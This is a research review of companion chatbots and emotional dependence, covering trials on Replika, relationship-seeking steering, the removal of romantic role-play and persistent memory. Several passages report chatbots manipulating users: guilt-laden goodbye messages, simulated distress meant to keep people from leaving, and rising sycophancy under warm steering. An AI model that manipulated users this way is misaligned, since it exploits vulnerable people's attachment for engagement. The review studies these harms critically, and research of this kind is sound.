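Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a whole product, Replika, with word games such as Wordle. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play the games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a score for how satisfied people are with their relationships and sense of belonging), or in how they thought the activity had affected their interactions with other people. Replika users reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano had also expected lonely or psychologically vulnerable participants to report larger effects on their social lives,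 but found no sign of this among the vulnerable participants.

Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had kept using it after the trial ended, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). Only six people were still using Replika by then, while 26 were still playing the games. This is good evidence that most people who try Replika for three weeks do not get hooked on it. However, continued use measures only engagement, and the follow-up did not measure whether the six remaining Replika users had come to need it.

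The trial was also small, with about 78 people in each group, so it would usually miss any difference smaller than roughly 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect in psychology. Its participants were paid volunteers, whereas people who download Replika on their own often do so for company.

Replika users who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, such as feelings or consciousness, also reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends, and the reported effects were mostly positive. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as human, which in turn makes it matter more to their social lives. But they didn't vary how human Replika seemed, so this order is assumed rather than tested. The pattern might also arise because optimistic people rate everything about the chatbot more highly, including its mind and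 its benefits. Seeing the chatbot as more human made no detectable difference on the social health questionnaire, which did not ask people to judge the chatbot's influence.

In a five-week study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to a general chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, the first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Dependence may follow attachment later, or only in some people, but five weeks is too short to tell.

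Texting a chatbot may also fail to reduce loneliness even when texting a person does. In a trial whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a human peer or keeping a short journal. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness fell among students who texted a peer but not among those who texted the chatbot. The trial tested for a benefit, and its results do not indicate that Sam made anyone dependent.

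### Whether distress comes first

Without an experiment, the best way to tell whether chatbot use leads to distress or distress leads to use is to measure both repeatedly. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the four surveys were four months apart, and that at each one between 26% and 30% of people had used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

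People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots at the next. More social use also predicted more isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection.

The evidence that distress leads to use is therefore firmer than the evidence that use leads to distress, which rests on a single survey question about isolation. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. One explanation for their results is a vicious circle, in which a lonely person turns to a chatbot and becomes lonelier. Another is a slow decline that began before either survey and first showed up as chatbot use. The researchers asked about breakups, moves and other major events, and found that they did not predict more chatbot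 use. That rules out some simple versions of the second explanation, but many declines are not set off by a major event.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched companion users with similar non-users, then compared how each group's language changed over time. Users wrote with more emotion and more attention to other people, but they also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. This method shows the companions' effect only if both groups would have changed in the same way without them. People may well start using a companion just as their lives begin to go wrong, and matching on their earlier posts would not detect that.

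The amount of use may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a survey of 404 regular companion users, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that use did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use, neuroticism and social network size did. PhillyVoice describes another study in which intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with few friends or relatives to confide in. Both findings are correlational, but they suggest that people who use a chatbot for the same amount of time can fare quite differently, and that a study that records only hours will group them together.

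None of this tests whether distress precedes dependence. Folk and Dunn measured social use, and a person can use a chatbot for advice twice a week without needing it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that link dependence or problematic use to depression, anxiety, low self-esteem and a fear of losing relationships. Some of these are long-standing traits, so they probably preceded the dependence in many cases. But even if a feature harmed mostly people who were already unhappy, it could still be a cause of that harm, and its maker could still change it.

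### Accounts of addiction on Reddit

Shen and colleagues studied people who already believed they had a problem. They searched Reddit for posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and analysed 334 of them, from 14 forums, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. Many of the writers said their chatbot use conflicted with the rest of their lives and that they had relapsed after trying to quit. Conflict and relapse are both standard components of behavioural addiction.

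The team sorted the accounts into three types. "Escapist roleplay" is absorption in an interactive fantasy, a "pseudosocial companion" takes the place of a friend or partner, and an "epistemic rabbit hole" is a compulsion to keep asking questions. Only the companion type closely matches the emotional dependence the trials measured. Someone who loses whole nights to a fantasy story may score low on needing the chatbot's support, and someone who can't stop asking it questions may not care about its personality. The types also seem to call for different remedies. Replacing the chatbot with another activity appeared to help most with roleplay.

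According to Shen and colleagues, all the types involve users getting exactly what they want with almost no effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. This description is plausible, but it applies to nearly every feature of a chatbot, which makes it hard to test or fix. The paper also gives a more specific example that the company could change quickly. In 2025, Character.AI showed people deleting their accounts a message warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

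These accounts cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they had no count of users who don't describe themselves that way. They also couldn't check anyone's symptoms. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a real disorder because evidence that it disrupts people's lives is lacking. The posts are a partial answer, since some people report serious disruption in them. For research on design features, the accounts are mainly useful for suggesting which features to test.

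### Testing a feature instead of hours

A design feature can affect dependence by increasing use of the chatbot, by changing the experience of using it, or both. Notifications probably work mostly by increasing use, while an affectionate personality might deepen attachment even if sessions stay the same length. Total use is therefore a result of design as well as a possible cause of harm, and a study that treats it only as a user trait will miss part of the product's effect.

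To measure a feature's whole effect, researchers need to switch it on for a random half of participants, let everyone use the chatbot as much as they like, and compare dependence between the groups without adjusting for time spent. If notifications doubled people's visits and the extra visits made them dependent, adjusting for visits would hide the harm. To test whether time itself does damage, researchers would need to randomly limit how long people can talk. Guingrich and Graziano's trial instead tested whether a whole app does more harm than another pastime. If Replika had proved more harmful, the trial could not have shown whether its memory, personality or daily rewards were to blame.

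Some trials have isolated a single feature, including Kirk and colleagues' trial of bond-seeking chatbots and a five-day trial of memory. Companies such as Chai and Meta could do the same in their A/B tests, but they have mostly published the effects on engagement. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That rule is reasonable, but it leaves a gap because a company can test whether a feature keeps people using a chatbot without measuring whether it makes them dependent.

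Serious dependence may be rare, so studying it requires large samples. If it affects 1% of users within a month and a feature doubles that to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Fang and colleagues had about 109 in each of their nine groups, or 327 for each mode, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size. On a service with 20 million monthly users, that effect would mean another 200,000 people with serious dependence.

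## Romantic and relationship-seeking behaviour

A companion app can present its chatbot as a partner before any conversation begins. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that basic conversation with Replika was free, while a subscription, at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, let users choose the chatbot's relationship status, from friend or mentor to partner or spouse. The spouse option invited users to "exchange vows and roleplay married life".

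On Character.AI, users supply most of the romantic framing. They had created 18 million characters by 2025 (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*), and a jealous boyfriend character written by one user can become a companion to many others. The company still decides which characters to allow and promote, so it could change this framing.

In conversation, a chatbot may also claim feelings and escalate the relationship. It may write that it missed the user, share an invented secret and ask for one in return, and weeks later talk about growing old together. Kirk and colleagues divide such relationship-seeking behaviour into humanlike cues and acts that build a bond. The cues include humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The acts are mainly disclosing more over time and showing personal investment in the user.

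Romance is only one form of relationship-seeking, and a general assistant can encourage a bond with the user without flirting. Researchers have tested relationship-seeking in general much better than romance. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, and scores rose by almost a point a year.

### Attachment and caregiving

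*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains why people are drawn to AI companions through two systems that psychologists use to describe close relationships.

According to attachment theory, stress moves people to seek out someone they see as protective. Psychologists first applied the theory to infants and their caregivers, and later to adults. They recognise an attachment by four markers. People try to stay close to the other person (proximity maintenance), suffer when that person is absent or lost (separation distress), turn to them for comfort (a safe haven), and draw confidence from the relationship to explore and act on their own (a secure base). People also have a caregiving system, which moves them to protect someone who appears distressed or vulnerable.

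De Freitas argues that companion chatbots provoke unusually strong attachment because they combine qualities that other targets of attachment have only in part. He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features, such as seeming to empathise, being always available and not judging, and credits only companions with all seven. A friend, for example, isn't always available and sometimes disapproves, while a dog never disapproves but can't tell its owner that her anger makes sense. These classifications are De Freitas's own, and he didn't measure any of the features.

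De Freitas's account of caregiving is more original. A chatbot that claims to be lonely or hurt can make a user feel responsible for it. A user who then leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. In the invented case of the student, the character had comforted her for months before it told her that it would sit alone in the dark. De Freitas suggests that caring for a chatbot may also leave users with less care for other people, which would isolate them in a separate way. Knox and colleagues had already listed a tendency to arouse protectiveness and high attachment anxiety among the potentially harmful traits of companions.

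The evidence for this theory is uneven. Surveys and interviews of Replika users fit the first three markers fairly well, but De Freitas acknowledges that support for the secure base is tentative. His direct evidence for caregiving is that companion apps use guilt and displays of need when users try to leave, and that these tactics increase engagement. Users might also stay out of curiosity or politeness, so this evidence doesn't show that caregiving keeps them there.

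He proposes two tests. If he is right, increasing users' attachment to a chatbot should make its appeals for care more effective. Guilt or a sense of responsibility should also help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for the comfort those users seek. For now, the idea that simulated need does more harm than ordinary warmth is a plausible hypothesis.

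### A trial with an adjustable dose

The best test so far of relationship-seeking behaviour is a trial by Kirk and colleagues. They controlled the behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes a model towards or away from a trait while it writes.

Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a simple way to find the pattern for a trait by recording the activations when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, then taking the difference. Adding this pattern, called a vector, to the model's activations should strengthen the trait. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector instead. They assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind more likely and subtracting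 it made the second kind more likely.

In the trial, they applied the vector at one middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*.

Here *h* is the layer's usual activations, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The team used five doses. The model was warmest and most relationship-seeking at λ = +1, and cold and formal at −1. Doses of +0.5 and −0.5 produced milder versions of these behaviours, and zero left the model unchanged. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that higher doses made the model seem steadily more relationship-seeking and that its replies stayed coherent.

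Telling a model in writing to be warm is simpler than steering it, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. The team tested this with simulated users who asked the chatbot partway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

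For the main trial, the team recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. For four weeks in the spring of 2025, participants talked with their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. About 400 people were assigned to each version. The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or UK policy, and gave half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Of those who signed up, 1,820 reached the final session.

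A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later. The team didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within each one.

### Effects after a month

The main analysis compares the average result at the two positive doses with the average at the two negative ones. Every outcome below uses a scale from 0 to 100.

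| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
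| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.48 |

The sadness rating is the trial's measure of separation distress. An extra six points is modest but hard to dismiss in a study of this size, since random assignment rules out the possibility that sadder people chose the warmer chatbot. The figure for future companionship is adjusted for what people intended before the trial. In the single-session study, the same difference was only 1.29 points a month later, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that only repeated contact changes what people want.

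The appeal of the warm versions faded as attachment grew. In the first conversation, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Separation distress rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot over time, whereas in human friendships people usually come to feel better understood, even as the novelty wears off.

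Moderate warmth had the strongest effects. Engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of around λ = +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the behaviour seems to have put some people off. With only five doses tested, the location of the peak is approximate. The median model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.28. Steady, moderate warmth may create more attachment than extravagant declarations of love, so looking only for such declarations could miss the problem. A company that tuned a chatbot to be as engaging as possible would probably end up near the dose that also produced the most attachment.

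Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down. Participants could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once, with no extra pay for staying. About 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest at the moderate dose, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall, partly because many participants also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot. The behavioural measure therefore only partly supports the questionnaire results.

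Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on psychosocial health over four weeks, as measured by two scores that combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (margin of error 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (margin of error 0.06). These margins rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad.

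People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. But they did no worse than the people who had only one session, so emotional conversations may have displaced something more useful without doing harm.

### Wanting more while liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can keep wanting something that gives less and less pleasure.

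To look for this pattern, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant. They measured liking by the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by the weekly sadness rating. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

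The 23.0% who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the team calls signals of dependency formation. This doesn't mean that 23% of chatbot users are becoming addicted. The figure covers participants at all doses, including those who talked to the cold versions, and it counts only the direction of each trend. Someone whose sadness rose slightly while their enjoyment fell slightly is therefore included.

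The more useful question is how much relationship-seeking adds to that share. Kirk and colleagues answer it with the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The published odds ratio implies rates of about 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one. When people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot were compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, there was about one additional case for every 11 people, or roughly 27% against 18%. This second comparison is closer to real companion use, but it changes both the chatbot's warmth and the type of conversation.

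The statistical evidence for the first figure is weak. The team used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a *p*-value of 0.025. An ordinary two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the combined figure is stronger, with a *p*-value of 0.002. In both cases, "harm" means a pattern in people's ratings and does not require that anyone became ill.

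### Limits of the comparison

Comparing against a relationship-avoiding chatbot probably makes the effects look larger than they would be in practice. Hardly any company sells a chatbot as cold as the coldest version in the trial. A product team would more likely choose between an ordinary assistant and a somewhat warmer one, and that change should have an effect of less than six points.

The vector changed several behaviours at once, so the trial can't show whether claimed feelings, self-disclosure or friendliness caused the extra attachment. Some of it may have come from the chatbot agreeing with people more, because the vector also increased sycophancy. In separate tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants experienced.

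Because everyone talked for about the same short time each day, the extra attachment probably came from the experience itself and not from heavier use. But the short sessions meant the trial could barely test whether a warm chatbot harms people by keeping them up late at night. The participants were ordinary adults whom the researchers paid to take part. Teenagers, and people who seek out a companion because they are lonely, could react more strongly.

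None of the conditions was romantic. The chatbot sought closeness, but it had no partner label or avatar and offered no sexual role-play.

### Evidence on romance

No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a romantic or a platonic chatbot. Surveys show that people with AI partners often value them highly. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* describes a study in which 21% of people who chatted with AI as a romantic partner preferred it to communicating with a real person, and 42% found it easier to talk to. People who already find other people difficult may be more likely to take up an AI partner, so these figures don't show that romance changed anyone's preferences.

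Interviews suggest that romance with AI affects people in different ways. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. This would help explain why the 16 young adults in Chen and Hiniker's *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reported both better well-being and difficulty leaving. If the proposal is right, an average across all users could again hide harm to some of them.

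For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Under 4% of those still using chatbots described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner, far too few to draw separate conclusions about them. People who kept up intense, companionship-focused or confiding use had slightly lower well-being, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the association. But the researchers measured chatbot use and in-person time in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first.

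The best evidence on romance comes from Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Reddit users reacted so strongly that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier versions of their companions.

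De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotional tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). The share of posts that were negative also rose, which did not happen at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts labelled as sad and found that 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

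Some of this was anger about a paid product. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. To separate grief from disappointment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, users rated how much they would mourn Replika at 64, compared with 55 for a favourite game character, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite app or car. This suggests that the bond was more than customer loyalty, at least for these users, whom the team recruited through Replika's official channels with the chief executive's help.

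Users who had never paid for erotic role-play also complained that their companions' personalities had changed, so the loss of sex may not have been the main problem. In an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues asked some to imagine an update that made their companion cold and rejecting. Those users rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for users who imagined an update that changed nothing. The option to restore the old version lowered the rating from 51 to 39. In another experiment, imagining that a more capable companion was also in love with over 600 other users raised mourning from 14 to 40. Imagined reactions may differ from real ones, but in both experiments people responded strongly to a threat to the relationship that had nothing to do with sex.

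The Replika episode is good evidence that removing the feature caused distress, because the change was sudden and users named it as the reason. It is weaker evidence that romance creates more dependence than friendship. In a survey of 101 Replika users, those in a romantic relationship with the chatbot felt closer to it than those who saw it as a friend, but people who already feel close may choose the partner setting. A later study that De Freitas summarises compared Replika's change with OpenAI's move to GPT-5. Replika users showed more sadness and signs of poor mental health, which is consistent with a partner label deepening attachment, but the products also attract different people and the updates changed different things.

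An incident record could name two causes for the episode. Replika had sold people a romantic bond, and it then withdrew part of that bond without warning. If the record named only the withdrawal, readers could conclude that companies should never remove such features, even from children. Naming only the romance would leave out how much a gradual change or an early option to revert might have helped. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), no platform has deliberately designed how these relationships end.

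### Relief from loneliness

Companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. De Freitas reviews experiments, including his own, in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-focused assistant. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, each session reduced loneliness again, but the effect did not build up.

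There is some evidence of longer-lasting benefits. In a six-week study of college students that De Freitas describes, a companion designed for wellness reduced loneliness compared with no intervention and made students feel more connected to their university. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. These self-reports are hard to check, but if even a fraction are accurate, the benefit is large on an app with millions of users.

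These results conflict less with the less favourable trials than they first appear to. In the trial of the chatbot Sam, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than the chatbot did, but De Freitas points out that the human pairs had briefly met in person and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones right after a conversation, but that advantage shrank over the month and did not show up in the health questionnaires. A companion can plausibly relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely by the end of the month. Such temporary relief still has value, though having to keep coming back for it could also be how dependence starts.

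De Freitas would therefore keep the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and empathic replies, and remove simulated distress and appeals to guilt. That seems a sensible place to start, since a chatbot can comfort people without claiming to suffer when they leave. But the comforting features may also do harm. Kirk and colleagues' vector raised warmth and claimed emotion together, so either could have caused the extra sadness. Separating their effects would take a trial comparing a warm chatbot that never claims to need the user with an equally warm one that does.

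## Persistent memory

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next and works only from the text it receives each time. If a companion chatbot asks on Thursday how Wednesday's exam went, the app has saved a note about the exam and added it to the new conversation. Persistent memory is mostly ordinary software around the model, and the company decides what to save, how long to keep it and when to use it.

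### How a memory reaches the next conversation

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the basic arrangement in general assistants. A model first picks out facts about the user that seem worth keeping. ChatGPT can do this at every turn, while Claude does it at the end of a session. The app stores the results as a set of short statements, *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}. When the user opens a new conversation with a message *q*, the app builds the prompt

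*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*],

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The memories usually sit in the system prompt, and the model writes its reply to the whole of *p*.

Prompts that outsiders have extracted from these products suggest that assistants usually insert all saved memories at the start of every conversation. An app can instead retrieve only some of them. One method converts each memory and the new message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then inserts the memories whose numbers are close enough to the message's. Another uses a second model to select the memories. Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT can also carry over details from uploaded files and connected apps.

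Google DeepMind researchers published the full instructions for one such memory. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had a model summarise each day's conversation in two parts, one about the user and one about what the two had discussed. The instructions asked for details, such as that someone has fond childhood memories of eating fondue, rather than just that they like it. From the second day, the model merged each new conversation into the existing summary. The chatbot then received the summary, with instructions to tailor its replies to the user without mentioning the summary. For example, it could recommend the library as a good, quiet place to study, but shouldn't say it knew the user liked quiet places.

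Kirk and colleagues built daily summaries and combined them into weekly ones. The summaries also recorded the chatbot's earlier advice and any details it had given about its own identity, which helps a character stay consistent from day to day.

Mistakes can persist as well. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which presents a research design for remembering long emotional-support conversations, warns that wrong or over-interpreted memories can influence later replies. It includes an example note that a person has friends but feels the friends are too busy to talk. If the friends were busy only that month, the note would soon be out of date, and the chatbot might go on treating the person as someone with nobody to turn to.

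### Why memory might deepen attachment

The main argument is that people grow attached to someone who knows them. Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, holds that relationships deepen as people disclose more subjects about themselves in more intimate detail. A chatbot that remembers can use each disclosure to make its next reply more personal, which may encourage further disclosure, whereas a user has to start again every day with a chatbot that forgets. Research on CareCall, a system for public health check-ins, provides some support for this. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the system's long-term memory made conversations more familiar and led people to share more about their health.

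Memory also makes a companion app harder to leave. Someone who has spent a year telling a companion about her family would have to tell it all again elsewhere, and no rival app could match what the first one has stored. This could keep her on the app even if she had stopped enjoying it, so a questionnaire about closeness might not detect the effect.

Persistent memory also gives a chatbot a continuous character. A stored nickname or an old joke lets a user think of the chatbot as a particular individual, whom she could miss or lose. But memory could also put people off, since a machine bringing up a remark from three weeks ago can be unsettling.

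### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues is the most direct test of memory so far. Participants talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships with other people, on assigned topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them based on a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them. The analysis covers 992 people who completed all five days.

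People with the memory chatbot noticed that it was more personal, but their average closeness to it was only 0.03 points higher than in the group without any personalisation. The margin of error was about 0.25 points, so memory could have had a small effect. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five days in the group without personalisation, so repeated use clearly had a larger effect than memory.

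To test over-reliance, the researchers asked participants at the end to think of new uses for a household object. The chatbot offered suggestions, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Those with the memory chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group, but they accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion on average (*p* = 0.027). This difference could easily be chance, because the team ran many exploratory comparisons like this one without correcting for their number.

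The result on disclosure is a little more convincing. Participants in all groups rated their conversations as about equally intimate, but the researchers' count of personal details in the messages rose faster with memory (*p* = 0.011). In the fitted trends, the gap was about 0.1 disclosures on the first day, when there was nothing to remember yet, and about 0.5 on the fifth. If memory encourages people to share, one would expect the gap to grow as the chatbot has more to remember. However, this analysis was also exploratory, and the difference in the overall averages (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed significance.

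Some exploratory results went the other way. After the study, people in the memory group were less likely than the control group to agree that it is acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots. Both groups had also become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, so memory can't explain that change.

The memory group's chatbot differed from the control group's in its instructions as well as its memory. It was told to personalise its replies from the first day, when it had no memories to use. Participants in the memory group were already less inclined than the control group to take their chatbot's advice that day. The researchers suggest that the difference in instructions may explain this. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of stored text and instructions to use it.

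### Memory in the four-week trial

In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues gave 999 participants a chatbot with memory and 997 a chatbot without it, across all the warm and cold versions. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot did not.

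Even so, memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It did change what people took the chatbot to be:

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Effect of memory | Effect of a warm version over a cold one |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +2.98 | +14.48 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +4.53 | +11.01 |

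Both effects of memory are statistically significant but small, especially the first, which could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.5 points given the margin of error. They fit the idea that continuity makes a chatbot seem more like an individual. It's unclear whether a three-point shift towards "friend" makes anyone more dependent, and it probably has little effect on the average person over four weeks.

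Warm replies apparently give people some sense of being known even when the chatbot has no record of them, which complicates any attempt to blame memory for an incident. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one, about a quarter of the difference that memory made.

A user's statement that the chatbot "remembered everything about me" is weak evidence that the app used a memory function. The chatbot may have been repeating something from earlier in the same conversation, or just being friendly. An investigator would need to know whether memory was switched on, what it had stored, and whether the app inserted any of it into the conversation in question. Removing memory from an affectionate companion might therefore leave much of the user's sense of being understood intact.

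But neither result rules out harm from memory combined with other features. The effects in the table are averages over all the versions, including the coldest, and a cold chatbot may not be very appealing even if it remembers someone's childhood. In the invented case of the student, the stored remark about her father mattered because the character used it to make her feel guilty about leaving. Memory could have made that message much more powerful without increasing her attachment on ordinary days.

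### What users describe

People deeply involved with a chatbot often care a lot about its memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people, mostly ChatGPT users, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All 19 expressed affection for the chatbot and came to see it as sentient. Participants devised elaborate rituals and coded messages to carry the memory of their chatbot into a new session and check that it was still the same one. One asked the chatbot to write a passage that would preserve its personality, then pasted the passage into successive conversations and kept revising it. Many feared that the company would erase their chatbot, and in some cases this fear seemed to feed delusions about its developers.

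These are the most vivid signs that continuity can bind people to a chatbot, and they are consistent with the Reddit accounts of distress after a companion's memory changed. But they don't show that memory created the bond, because people who paste in text to give a chatbot a memory presumably do so because they are already attached. Moore and colleagues also chose participants who had come to harm, so the logs can't show how often people use the same feature without trouble.

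In ordinary use, memory seems to matter most when it fails. Quan and colleagues had 19 people use an emotional-support companion for 14 days, over 1,093 sessions. Remembered experiences made the support feel more personal, but participants were put off when the companion forgot their corrections. People may soon take being remembered for granted, in which case it would have little effect on their daily ratings of closeness.

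### What a few weeks cannot show

The trials and the users' accounts may both be right, because the users had much more history with their chatbots than the trial participants did. Participants in the five-day trial talked for 75 to 100 minutes in total, little more than the average Character.AI user spent on the app in a day. Those in the four-week trial talked for at most about three and a half hours. After so little time, a chatbot doesn't have much to remember, and a person who leaves gives up very little.

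For the same reason, neither trial could test whether a long history with a companion keeps users from leaving. That would require following people who had built one up. A company could do this fairly humanely by offering a random half of its long-term users a file of their companion's memories to take to another app. If more users left in that half than in the other, the stored history had been keeping some of them on the app.

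The research chatbots were also more restrained than commercial companions. Participants were paid to discuss set topics with an assistant they hadn't chosen, and they knew when the interactions would end. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues' model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. They told it to use its memories discreetly, whereas a companion app's character might say it has been thinking about what the user said last week. They also told it not to guess at anything the user hadn't stated, so the trial doesn't cover memories that consist of a model's guesses about a person.

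I would expect longer trials to find some effect on attachment, mostly among heavy users.

### Memory and flattery

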